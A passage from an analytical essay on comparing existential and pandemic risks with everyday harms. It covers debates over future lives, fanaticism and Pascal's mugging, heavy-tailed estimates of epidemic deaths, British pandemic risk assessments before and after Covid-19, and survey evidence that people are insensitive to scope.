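In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸ is larger than it sounds because it is a cut in the cumulative risk over ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many of the researchers he discusses expect for this century. Thorstad thinks calculations should use the risk in this and nearby centuries, because nobody alive today can control the risk in the year 50,000.

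A second correction accounts for background risk, the chance that something else kills everyone a policy has saved. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological disaster by 1%. They assumed humanity would otherwise keep a population of 10 billion for a million years. Thorstad recalculates the cost per life-year with a total extinction risk of 20% a century, and then again assuming the spending reduces biological risk only in this century.

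| Biological extinction risk per century | Original cost per life-year | With a total risk of 20% | With the benefit limited to this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.125 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.014% | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| 0.008% | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 |
| 0.00016% | $1,600 | $625,000 | $3.1 million |

Thorstad's benchmark is about $100 per life-year, roughly what the best global health charities achieve. After both corrections, reducing biological risk costs more than that even on the highest estimate of the risk. If the total risk is 1%, the lowest cost estimate falls to $13 per life-year, so the result depends heavily on how dangerous the rest of the future is.

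The estimates of future population may also be too high. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, and in many countries fewer than two. Thorstad reports a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66 and the population shrinks until only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ is over 300,000 times higher. But demographers can't know how many children families will want in a thousand years, and a 1% chance that the population stays at 10 billion for a million years would by itself add a trillion expected lives.

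To see the effect on a risk ranking, suppose the pandemic from the earlier example threatens the whole world. It has a 1% yearly chance of killing 1% of 8 billion people, so its expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year. The table gives the yearly chance at which extinction would have the same expected toll, if a life that never begins counts as much as a death.

| Future lives counted | Source of the figure | Yearly chance of extinction at which the two tie |
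|---|---|---|
| None | Strict neutrality | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30 billion | Geruso and Spears's projection | 1 in 47,500 |
| 40 billion | 10 billion a century, 20% risk each century | 1 in 60,000 |
| 10 trillion | 10 billion a century, 0.1% risk each century | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 10¹⁶ | Bostrom's conservative estimate | 1 in 12.5 billion |

Replacing neutrality with a modest count of future people shifts the point at which the risks tie by a factor of about five, and replacing that count with Bostrom's shifts it by a factor of more than 200,000.

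### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

When as many as 10⁵² lives are at stake, almost any chance of affecting them outweighs any ordinary good. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, shows where this reasoning can lead. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will do it. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected gain is nearly 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

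Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable. But this justifies refusing every such offer only if his confidence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and the mugger can choose the size of the promise after hearing the probability. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint in a pub, and his argument doesn't rely on magic. He appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

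*In defence of fanaticism* argues for accepting bets with this structure. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is a value V so large that a chance of V at that probability is better than v for certain. He finds this counterintuitive but thinks intuition is a poor guide here. In one study he cites, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with one of 1 in a million. But the same weakness should make people suspicious of the probabilities used in these bets, because someone who can't tell 1 in 100 from 1 in a million has little basis for estimating a probability as 1 in 10 quadrillion.

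The stronger defence of fanaticism is that the alternatives are also bad. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

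There are three ways to respond:

- Accept every swap, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless.
- Refuse at some point, and so pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a minute increase in risk, which they call timid.
- Say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This abandons transitivity, on which Norcross's argument about headaches also relies.

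A timid view often rests on the idea that value has a ceiling, which makes decisions depend on people whom nobody can affect. Suppose the value of a world with n billion happy lives is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If nobody else ever lived, creating a billion lives for certain (worth 0.5) would be better than an even chance of creating three billion (0.375). If 100 billion other people had already lived happily, the gamble would be better, because each extra billion would then add almost the same value. An official would therefore need to know how many happy people had lived in the past, including in ancient Egypt, before deciding which disaster to prevent.

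Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also argues that rejecting fanaticism across the board conflicts with very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be made better or worse. But Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that the general principles behind Wilkinson's and Beckstead and Thomas's arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism, although restricted versions of them support it. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, thinks formal decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can then set it aside without being irrational.

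### Ignoring very small chances

Bradley Monton proposes treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He argues that people who always maximise expected utility can end up poor or close to death for no benefit, as Pascal would if he kept giving his money to muggers who promised him huge but very unlikely rewards. The rule is simple, and many risk registers already do something similar by leaving out the least likely scenarios.

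The main problem with ignoring improbable disasters is that the size of a probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose an official ignores any disaster with a yearly chance below one in a million. Ten independent hazards, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 2 million, would all drop off the list, although the chance that at least one of them occurs is about 1 in 200,000. Merging the ten into a single entry would put them back on the list. So would measuring the risk over a century, since each has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in that time. Splitting a likely disaster into enough separate scenarios would remove it from the list.

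An official could apply the cut-off to the total chance of an outcome, such as human extinction this century, from all causes combined. That prevents the worst abuses, but as with a risk register's cut-off, a small difference in probability can still decide whether an outcome counts at all. Giving less weight to estimates with weaker evidence would avoid this problem, but the weights would be a matter of judgment.

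### When risk aversion favours extinction

Richard Pettigrew argues that caution can be a reason not to prioritize preventing extinction, even though it seems to be a reason to do so. A long future might contain vast suffering instead of vast happiness. He uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would.

An invented example shows how. Suppose that extinction now is worth 0 and that survival has three possible results: a 2% chance of a long, miserable future worth −100, a 93% chance that humanity dies out fairly soon anyway (0) and a 5% chance of a long, happy future worth +100. The expected value of survival is 5 − 2 = 3, so survival is better. A risk-averse person starts from the worst result and adds each improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well:

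−100 + 0.98² × 100 + 0.05² × 100 = −3.71.

Survival is now worse than extinction, even though the happy future is two and a half times as likely as the miserable one. If the chance of the miserable future stayed at 2%, survival would be better than extinction only if the chance of the happy one were more than about 20%, ten times as high.

Few people would accept Pettigrew's conclusion that caution is a reason to hasten the end of humanity, and his argument for it rests on disputable assumptions. It assumes that possible suffering is on the same scale as possible happiness, that both add up without limit, and that the altruist is risk-averse about the total. Andreas Mogensen also disputes the claim that respecting other people's attitudes to risk requires this kind of caution when choosing for future generations. Even so, the argument is a serious problem for anyone who ranks extinction first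 because of the enormous future at stake and also thinks that policy should guard against the worst case.

### A 1% risk and a one-in-a-trillion risk

These puzzles matter much less when extinction is reasonably likely. If the risk is 1% a century, or about 1 in 10,000 a year, each person alive is as likely to die from extinction as from the worldwide pandemic above. The two risks therefore rank equally if only people alive today count, and giving any weight to later generations puts extinction first. A sensible official would not set a probability cut-off high enough to exclude a 1% risk.

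By contrast, a one-in-a-trillion risk per century carries 0.008 expected deaths a century among people now alive. Including Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives raises the expected loss to about 100 lives a year, still far below the pandemic's 800,000. The risk outranks the pandemic only if more than about 8 × 10¹⁹ future lives are at stake. Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² exceeds that threshold, but the fanaticism objection applies to ranking the risk first on that basis.

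An action can have a tiny effect even on a large risk. A government programme that cut a 1% risk of extinction by a tenth would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of averting it, which is a normal bet for a government. A single donor might change the risk by one part in a trillion and wonder whether giving is like paying Pascal's mugger. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such work with voting, where one person rarely decides the result but the voters together always do. The comparison is fair if the donors' combined effect is large enough to matter and there is some evidence for it, whereas the mugger's promise would be no more credible if a million people paid him.

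## What the record of pandemics and seasonal disease shows

The two-hazard example assumed a 1% chance of a severe pandemic each year. Historical records can test that assumption, but they are a weaker guide than their length suggests, because a few epidemics account for most of the recorded deaths.

### A century of influenza and Covid-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that seasonal influenza kills between 290,000 and 650,000 people a year through respiratory illness. Estimates for the influenza pandemic of 1918–20 range from 20 million to 100 million deaths, and *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses 32 million. Three smaller influenza pandemics followed. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) gives 2 million deaths for the one that began in 1957, 1 million for 1968 and 364,000 for 2009. For Covid-19,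 WHO estimates 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without the pandemic) in 2020 and 2021.

Dividing these deaths by the number of years gives an average annual toll to compare with that of seasonal influenza. The average depends heavily on which years are counted.

| Pandemics counted | Years | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957, 1968 and 2009 | 1919–2019 | 33,000 |
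| The same, with Covid-19 | 1919–2025 | 171,000 |
| The same, with 1918 at 20 million deaths | 1918–2025 | 354,000 |
| The same, with 1918 at 32 million | 1918–2025 | 465,000 |
| The same, with 1918 at 100 million | 1918–2025 | 1.1 million |

At the end of 2019, an analyst who averaged pandemic deaths over the previous 101 years would have concluded that seasonal influenza kills about 14 times as many people a year as pandemics do. Including Covid-19 raises the pandemic average fivefold. Starting the count in 1918 instead of 1919 nearly triples it again, to the middle of WHO's range for annual deaths from seasonal influenza.

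The world also had only about 1.9 billion people in 1918. A pandemic that killed the same share of 8 billion would kill about 137 million, and scaling up the earlier pandemics likewise raises the average to about 1.5 million deaths a year. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, questions this kind of adjustment because it isn't clear that deaths grow in proportion to the world's population. The average also depends on which diseases are included. Adding HIV/AIDS, which Cirillo and Taleb put at 30 million deaths, would raise the unscaled average from 465,000 to about 743,000.

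The average death toll of seasonal disease is much easier to estimate than that of pandemics. *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health* examines deaths from pneumonia and influenza between 1979 and 2011 and puts the chance of exceeding the highest death rate in that period at 3% a year, about what one would guess from a single worst case in 33 years. A record of that length might contain no severe pandemic.

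### Why the average can keep rising

Pandemic deaths are hard to average because their distribution probably has a heavy tail, in which rare, very large events carry much of the total harm. The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is a power law. If u is the smallest toll that counts, the chance that an epidemic kills more than x people is

P(X > x) = (u/x)^α, for x of at least u.

The exponent α determines how quickly large epidemics become rare. When the toll rises tenfold, the chance of exceeding it falls by a factor of 10^α, which is 100 if α is 2, 10 if α is 1 and about 3 if α is ½. The average toll is finite if α is above 1, because the chance then falls faster than the toll rises, and infinite otherwise.

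If α = ½ and u = 1,000, half of all epidemics kill more than 4,000 people, one in ten kills more than 100,000 and one in a hundred kills more than 10 million. If a historian finds n epidemics that follow this pattern exactly, the largest kills 1,000 × n² people, the second largest a quarter as many, the third a ninth, and so on.

| Epidemics in the record | Median toll | Largest toll | Average toll |
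|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 15,500 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 10 million | 163,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 1 billion | 1.6 million |

Each time the record grows tenfold, the average does too, although the disease process hasn't changed and the typical epidemic is no worse. The largest event accounts for more than 60% of the deaths in every row. If α were 2, the average would settle at about 2,000.

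An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true average must be finite. Counting anything above 8 billion deaths as 8 billion gives an average of about 5.7 million in this example, more than 1,400 times the median. Even in the record of 1,000 epidemics, the average is less than a third of that figure. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) likewise argues that the mean for pandemics is so far out in the tail that one almost never observes it, so forecasters should forecast something else.

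The exponent of ½ has some basis in theory. Corral explains that a simple model of contagion produces it when each infected person infects one other on average. Control measures might move a large epidemic towards that average by reducing the number of people each case infects. But Corral stresses that the model is highly idealised, and real epidemics could have a different exponent or no power law at all.

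### Seventy-two epidemics since 429 BC

Cirillo and Taleb collected 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens to Covid-19, for which they use an April 2020 figure of about 133,500 deaths. The average toll is 4.9 million deaths and the median is 76,000. The Black Death, at 137.5 million deaths, accounts for nearly two-fifths of the total.

One of their tests takes the epidemics in date order and, after each one, divides the largest toll so far by the sum of all tolls so far. If the average toll is finite, this ratio should shrink towards zero as the list grows. It doesn't, which suggests that extremely large epidemics keep occurring.

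Cirillo and Taleb then estimated the tail from the epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, a third of those on the list. Because an epidemic can't kill more people than the world contains, they first rescaled the death tolls so that 7.7 billion became infinity. This hardly changes the recorded tolls, and even the Black Death's rises by less than 1%. They fitted a curve to the rescaled tolls, which gave an α of about 0.62, and then converted the result back to ordinary death tolls. The estimated average was 20.1 million for epidemics above 200,000 deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the record, and 7 million for all epidemics on the list, compared with 4.9 million. They call the corrected average a "shadow mean" because it includes disasters that could happen but haven't yet.

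To check the result, they changed every toll at random by up to 20%, and separately removed up to seven epidemics at random, repeating each test 10,000 times. The estimates of α stayed below 1. But as Corral points out, resampling a list can't correct for epidemics that are missing from it. The list contains 11 epidemics since 2008 but only one, the Black Death, between 735 and 1485. Corral also names ten years in which epidemics began that killed more than 10,000 people in Spain but are missing from the list.

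Corral's main objection is that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits equally well. Very large epidemics are still possible under this distribution, but they become rare faster than under a power law, and the average death toll is finite. Corral simulated lists of 72 epidemics from a log-normal distribution and found that they passed Cirillo and Taleb's tests in the same way as the real list. The estimate of α also rises with the minimum death toll used, from 0.34 for epidemics above about 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and more than 1 for the very largest, as one would expect if the true distribution were log-normal.

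Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. Corral compares estimates of the average death toll among epidemics that kill at least a million people. The 18 in the record killed about 21 million on average, while the log-normal curve gives 109 million and a power law with α below 1 gives infinity. Choosing the power law might be prudent, but Corral treats that as a question of how cautious to be, which can't be settled with the data.

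Cirillo and Taleb conclude that nobody should compare deaths from epidemics with deaths from car crashes or falls from ladders, or base precautions on expected averages. They are right that a few decades without a major pandemic are weak evidence about the danger. But a health ministry still has to divide its budget between pandemics and everyday illness, which requires some comparison. Their own shadow mean is also an average, since it is an expected loss. Corral's criticism doesn't make the tail safe to ignore, because the log-normal curve also gives very large expected tolls.

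### The yearly chance of an extreme epidemic

Ranking risks requires knowing how often such epidemics occur. Marani and colleagues estimate this from a list of 476 epidemics since 1600. They measure each epidemic by its intensity, the share of the world's population it kills per year while it lasts. The 1918 pandemic killed about 32 million of 1.9 billion people over three years, an intensity of 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year.

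A curve of epidemic intensity was fitted to 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, leaving out later ones because vaccines and treatments cut many of them short. Death tolls survive for 182 of the 395. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people, and only the dates and durations survive for the remaining 105. The curve's tail follows a power law with an α of about 0.71, and on this curve roughly one epidemic in 285 is at least as intense as the 1918 pandemic.

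The second step accounts for the number of epidemics in a year, which varied ninefold. If each epidemic has a chance p of staying below a given intensity, all n epidemics in a year stay below it with probability pⁿ, and at least one reaches it with probability 1 − pⁿ. With three epidemics a year, the chance of one as intense as the 1918 epidemic is about 1%, close to their figure for that period. Their result for 2000–2019 is 0.25%, which implies an average of about 0.7 epidemics a year.

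| Epidemic at least as intense as | Deaths per 1,000 people a year | Average interval | Chance in any year | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, as recorded by mid-2021 | 0.33 | 59 years | 1.7% | 82% |
| Covid-19 with eight times the deaths | 2.63 | 209 years | 0.5% | 38% |
| The 1918 pandemic | 5.7 | 400 years | 0.25% | 22% |

Marani and colleagues describe 38% as the lifetime chance of a pandemic similar to Covid-19. That figure, in the middle row, rests on the assumption that lockdowns and other measures prevented seven-eighths of the deaths, as modelling suggested for some countries. Their interval of 59 years between pandemics as intense as the one people actually experienced implies a much higher lifetime chance.

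These estimates can replace the assumed 1% chance in the earlier example. If the imaginary pandemic killed 1% of the population in a single year, and struck the country as hard as the rest of the world, its yearly chance on the fitted curve would be about 0.17%. If the same number of deaths occurred over two years, the chance would be about 0.27%. Both figures are well below 1%, but two to three times the chance at which the pandemic and the mild illness have the same expected loss.

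The true uncertainty is wider than the published range of 332 to 489 years between pandemics like that of 1918. Marani and colleagues obtained that range by randomly changing the recorded intensities of epidemics by up to 50%. It doesn't account for the choice of curve, or for the assumption that epidemics from before antibiotics are a good guide to the severity of modern ones. The frequency of epidemics may also change. Outbreaks of new diseases became more frequent between 1940 and 2000, and Marani and colleagues calculate that tripling the current rate would shorten the interval to 127 years.

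The intensity measure also leaves out duration. A disease that kills 2 million people a year for 20 years is less intense than one that kills 20 million in a single year, even though it kills twice as many people in total. Measuring intensity makes sense for planning hospital beds, but ranking risks by total harm requires duration too.

In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended the curve much further and estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur at least once every 12,000 years on average, assuming a vaccine or treatment takes a year. Such a pandemic would be nearly 90 times as intense as the 1918 pandemic, the most extreme event in their data. The journal article does not include the estimate. A curve that fits diseases killing up to about one person in 60 is very weak evidence of whether any disease could kill one in two.

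### Why estimates of expected loss differ

Expected deaths a year are the sum of the harm over the whole curve, including the part nobody has observed. With an α of 0.71, each tenfold increase in intensity adds nearly twice as much to the sum as the one before, so analysts have to choose a maximum intensity at which to end the curve.

The table applies Marani and colleagues' fitted curve to a world of 8 billion people, assuming 0.7 epidemics a year that each last one year. It counts any epidemic worse than the stated maximum as equal to the maximum.

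| Most intense epidemic allowed | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| As intense as 1918 (0.57% of the world's population a year) | 330,000 |
| Ten times as intense (5.7%) | 700,000 |
| Kills half of humanity in a year | 1.3 million |
| Kills everyone in a year | 1.7 million |

The first figure is near the bottom of WHO's range for seasonal influenza, and the last is more than double the top of that range. About four-fifths of the last figure comes from epidemics more intense than any on record. If epidemics lasted two years on average, every figure would double. On deaths alone, then, pandemics probably rank at or above seasonal influenza, but the historical record is not enough to determine how far above.

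Estimates also depend on how events are counted. Multiplying Cirillo and Taleb's average of 7 million deaths by their 72 epidemics in nearly 2,450 years gives about 206,000 deaths a year. Corral notes that their list has about one epidemic every two years since 2000, and at that rate the average gives 3.5 million deaths a year. The second figure is certainly too high, because most of the recent entries are small outbreaks that would have left no trace in the Middle Ages. They raise the rate but are not typical of the epidemics behind the average.

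In *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (2016), Fan, Jamison and Summers estimated that influenza pandemics cause more than 700,000 expected deaths a year. They valued those deaths at $490 billion and the lost income at $80 billion, for a total of $570 billion, or about 0.7% of the world's income. About 86% of that total therefore depends on the value they gave to a life, roughly $700,000 on average. Doubling that value would nearly double the total, even though the pandemic risk would be the same.

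Their estimate covers only influenza, so it would have missed Covid-19. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022) also counts the harm to education, which school closures made obvious. A comparison with seasonal disease should also include the lessons and working days lost to ordinary influenza. Otherwise, the pandemic would rank higher partly because researchers had studied its side effects more thoroughly.

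### Pandemic influenza at the top of the British list

Before Covid-19, the British Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment*, the classified document behind the public risk register, ranked an influenza-type pandemic as the most severe of all risks that nobody causes on purpose, with the top impact score of 5. Planners were to allow for 32.8 million people falling ill and 820,000 deaths, compared with up to 3,000 deaths in a severe cold spell and 2,000 in a heatwave. The number of people affected clearly counted for a great deal in the ranking.

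A coronavirus came under a separate entry for emerging infectious diseases, which had an impact score of 3. Officials modelled this scenario on South Korea's 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) and on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which spread to several countries in 2003. In an earlier assessment, the Cabinet Office had expected cases among returning travellers, their close contacts and hospital staff, but thought sustained spread through the UK unlikely.

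Neither entry described a coronavirus that would infect millions. Officials admitted in 2019 that they had low confidence in the smaller scenario and that a different airborne germ might not behave like the earlier ones, but the scores didn't reflect that doubt. If officials had assumed a 5% chance that an outbreak of an emerging disease would kill 200,000 people, that alone would have added 10,000 expected deaths, far more than a contained outbreak of MERS would cause.

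The division also affected what officials planned to have ready. The 2019 assessment's entry on influenza listed the need for stockpiles of medicines, advance purchase agreements, and plans for a surge of patients and for handling the dead. Contact tracing and quarantine facilities appeared under emerging diseases, where planners expected a much smaller outbreak. When a coronavirus caused a pandemic, the country needed contact tracing and quarantine facilities for an outbreak on the scale of pandemic influenza.

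The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report (Module 1, July 2024) that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The high ranking had led to a great deal of planning, including a national strategy for pandemic influenza in 2011 and a large exercise in 2016. But the strategy was out of date by 2020 and focused on coping with the disease instead of stopping it, and the government largely abandoned it once Covid-19 arrived. The Inquiry also criticised the reliance on a single reasonable worst-case scenario and recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios and ways to prevent them.

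Part of this failure came from how people used the ranking. The foreword to the 2019 assessment told readers to focus on planning instead of on where a risk fell on the grid, and the text warned that choosing one scenario for a group of risks could hide their combined likelihood. Officials knew about the weakness that mattered most, but the warning didn't lead anyone to build a contact-tracing system.

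Britain's experience of one pandemic can show that a high ranking is not enough to prepare a country, but not how much the ranking helped, because nobody knows what Britain would have done if influenza had been tenth on the list. Stockpiles, draft plans and trained officials may have saved lives even though they were meant for a different disease. Britain's experience also doesn't show that a different ranking method would have worked better. An expected-loss calculation based on the assumption that coronaviruses could not spread widely would have led to the same mistake.

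### Changes since the Inquiry

The UK Government (2025) reported progress in July 2025 on each of the Inquiry's ten recommendations. The Cabinet Office now jointly leads on dangers that affect the whole of government, such as pandemics and national power cuts, and has written an operational plan for each catastrophic risk. The government also planned to begin a review of its risk assessment method in late 2025, which would look at how to give more prominence to variations and additional scenarios. It declined to write a single strategy for all emergencies across the UK, which it thought would be unwieldy.

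Two other changes deal more directly with what went wrong in 2020. The government is working with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a trial method that considers both the impact of a broader range of scenarios and the country's ability to respond to them. It also scheduled a national pandemic exercise, PEGASUS, for autumn 2025 and further large exercises every year from 2026 to 2030. An exercise can reveal that a plan doesn't work, which a risk's position on a grid can't do. The update mostly lists plans, committees and tools, and the money and staff may not follow.

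When UKHSA published its Health Security Risk Assessment in June 2026, it noted that nobody had previously compared the full range of threats for which the agency is responsible. UKHSA groups infectious diseases by how they spread and gives influenza and coronavirus pandemics separate scenarios. A contained outbreak of avian influenza, with 2,000 cases and 500 deaths, has its own entry, which refers readers to the influenza pandemic scenario if containment fails. In 2019, the emerging-disease scenario had no corresponding scenario for a coronavirus that escaped control. UKHSA also uses arrows on the grid to show its confidence in each score, and considers which groups would suffer most, including people in prisons and care homes.

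Some of the old problems remain. Only the respiratory diseases have pandemic scenarios, and UKHSA acknowledges that this may push them up the ranking. The agency didn't assess "Disease X", the usual name for a germ nobody has yet identified, because it considered its method unsuitable for a hypothetical threat. It expects such a disease to resemble one of the existing scenarios. The government made a similar assumption when it modelled new coronaviruses on MERS and SARS.

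The two pandemic scenarios also differ in their assumptions. In the influenza scenario, 33.5 million people have symptoms because the virus spreads before preventive measures can stop it. The coronavirus scenario has 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year, but it assumes that a vaccine is ready for rollout after about three months, whereas Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year. Assuming such a fast vaccine in a "worst case" may make a coronavirus look less dangerous than influenza for reasons unrelated to the viruses.

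The combined winter scenario is the most useful entry for comparing rare catastrophes with frequent harms. UKHSA puts it at 60,000 extra deaths, and estimates that the winter of 2022–23 caused about 44,000. A winter that bad would only have to be 1.7 times as likely as a pandemic like the coronavirus one to match its expected deaths in the first year. Planners who ranked the two by that measure alone could easily put the bad winter first, although a pandemic could go on causing deaths for longer.

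## Experiments and surveys on how people weigh numbers

An official who ranks a pandemic and a bad winter by expected deaths treats 100,000 deaths as a hundred times as bad as 1,000. Most people's reactions don't rise in proportion to the numbers. In some well-known surveys, people offered to pay about the same amount to prevent a small harm as to prevent one a hundred times larger. Researchers call this insensitivity to scope, and economists have argued for more than thirty years about whether it reflects what people value or how the surveys are designed.

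### Paying to save 2,000 birds or 200,000

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected officials to claim damages based on contingent valuation. This survey method asks people how much they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a clean shoreline. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to test the method. One member, Kevin Boyle, later wrote that Exxon did not pressure the team.

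Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. The shoppers read that migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil and that wire nets could cover the ponds. A random third read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another third read 20,000 and the rest read 200,000. All of them then stated the most their household would pay for the nets.

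Schkade and Payne, also funded by Exxon, later gave the same questionnaire to 87 people, who thought aloud to an interviewer as they answered. The table shows both sets of answers.

| | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mall survey, mean | $80 | $78 | $88 |
| Mall survey, median | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Thinking aloud, mean | $84 | $62 | $122 |
| Thinking aloud, mean without the two highest answers | $54 | $62 | $88 |
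| Thinking aloud, median | $25 | $30 | $50 |

The mall figures come from 855 usable answers. The researchers dropped people who gave no figure, gave an implausibly large one, or answered zero in protest at being asked to pay. None of the differences between the three groups was statistically significant, and the average payment per bird fell from 4 cents to about a twentieth of a cent.

Given the spread of the answers, the true difference between what households would pay for the smallest and largest programmes could be from about −$21 to +$37. The results are consistent with people paying a third more for a hundred times as many birds, but they make a doubling unlikely. Payments in strict proportion to the number of birds would reach $8,000 a household, which is unrealistic because people have limited budgets and other causes to support.

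Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, attributes the result to flaws in the survey. He also had a stake in the dispute, because he had led the State of Alaska's valuation of the damage. He objects that shoppers filled in the form quickly and without an interviewer, and that a few huge answers distorted the means. The form also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so anyone who looked at the percentages saw three small programmes. When Carson excluded the most extreme answers, payments rose by about $8.50 for each extra percentage point of the population saved. He concedes that the survey, taken at face value, supports insensitivity to scope.

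His wider case rests on more than 30 comparisons in which separate groups valued a smaller and a larger good, and payments were significantly higher for the larger one. They include surveys on road deaths, hospital waiting times and drinking water. Two of the largest used face-to-face interviews and extensive visual aids. A pilot survey about toxins in fish found no difference between a partial and a complete information programme, but a clearer questionnaire found one. People may also doubt that a very large programme will work. In one survey, respondents valued saving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they found the full plan implausible.

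This evidence refutes the claim that people always ignore scope. But Carson tests only whether people pay more for a larger benefit. A risk ranking depends on how much more, which he says economic theory doesn't determine. In his reanalysis of the think-aloud data, payments rise significantly with the number of birds, but his equation implies that they only about double between 2,000 and 200,000 birds. If people weighed deaths in the same way, a pandemic that killed 600,000 would seem twice as bad as a disaster that killed 6,000. The pandemic would then have to be at least half as likely as the disaster to rank as high, whereas by expected deaths it would have to be only a hundredth as likely.

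Carson also admits that in some early surveys on food safety, people's answers did not vary with the size of the risk. This is more worrying for risk ranking than the result about birds, because people's view of a rare catastrophe depends on how they handle small probabilities as well as large numbers.

Researchers have since turned to the size of the response. Desvousges, Mathews and Train used an "adding-up" test, which checks whether the amounts people pay for the parts of a programme, bought one after another, add up to what people pay for the whole. Whitehead (2024) acknowledges a mistake in his earlier criticism of their work, but says that correcting it does not change his conclusions and that Desvousges and his colleagues misread the literature.

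### Lives saved as a share of those at risk

Another possible explanation, given the percentages in the bird questionnaire, is that people respond to the share saved instead of the number. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, tested this in three studies. In the first two, participants judged a programme that saved a fixed number of lives to be more beneficial when fewer people were at risk. For example, saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 (41%) seemed better than saving 4,500 out of 250,000 (under 2%).

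In the third study, participants stated the minimum number of lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed sum of money. Slovic's 2007 essay *If I look at the mass I will never act* reports median answers of 9,000 lives when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. A health ministry that applied these medians would fund a treatment that saved 10,000 people from the smaller threat but not one that saved 50,000 from the larger.

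Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call the effect "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with how people notice a change in a stimulus less easily when it is already strong. But the effect has not replicated reliably. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated the first two studies but not the third, which bears most directly on budgets. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". Three attempts to repeat the first study found the opposite effect.

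Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, still holds that people value a life highly when it is the only one at risk, but that it loses its value when it is one of many. He calls this incoherent. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* likewise treats the preference for saving a high proportion as an error of reasoning. That seems right in most cases, since the 4,500 people survive whether or not others could be saved. But a low proportion can be a useful warning that a programme saves fewer lives than it appears to. If a relief agency protects 2% of a refugee camp from one disease, for example, the same people may die of another.

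The psychologist Christopher Olivola has a different explanation for why large death tolls seem similar to people. In an article for the British Academy, he argues that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most fatal events kill very few people, so ten more deaths raise a small accident above many others but hardly change the rank of a disaster that has killed thousands. He predicts that people in countries used to mass deaths will react differently from people in Britain. If he is right, the weight people give to a pandemic depends partly on which disasters they have seen in the news, a factor unrelated to how much its victims would lose.

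### One large accident or many small ones

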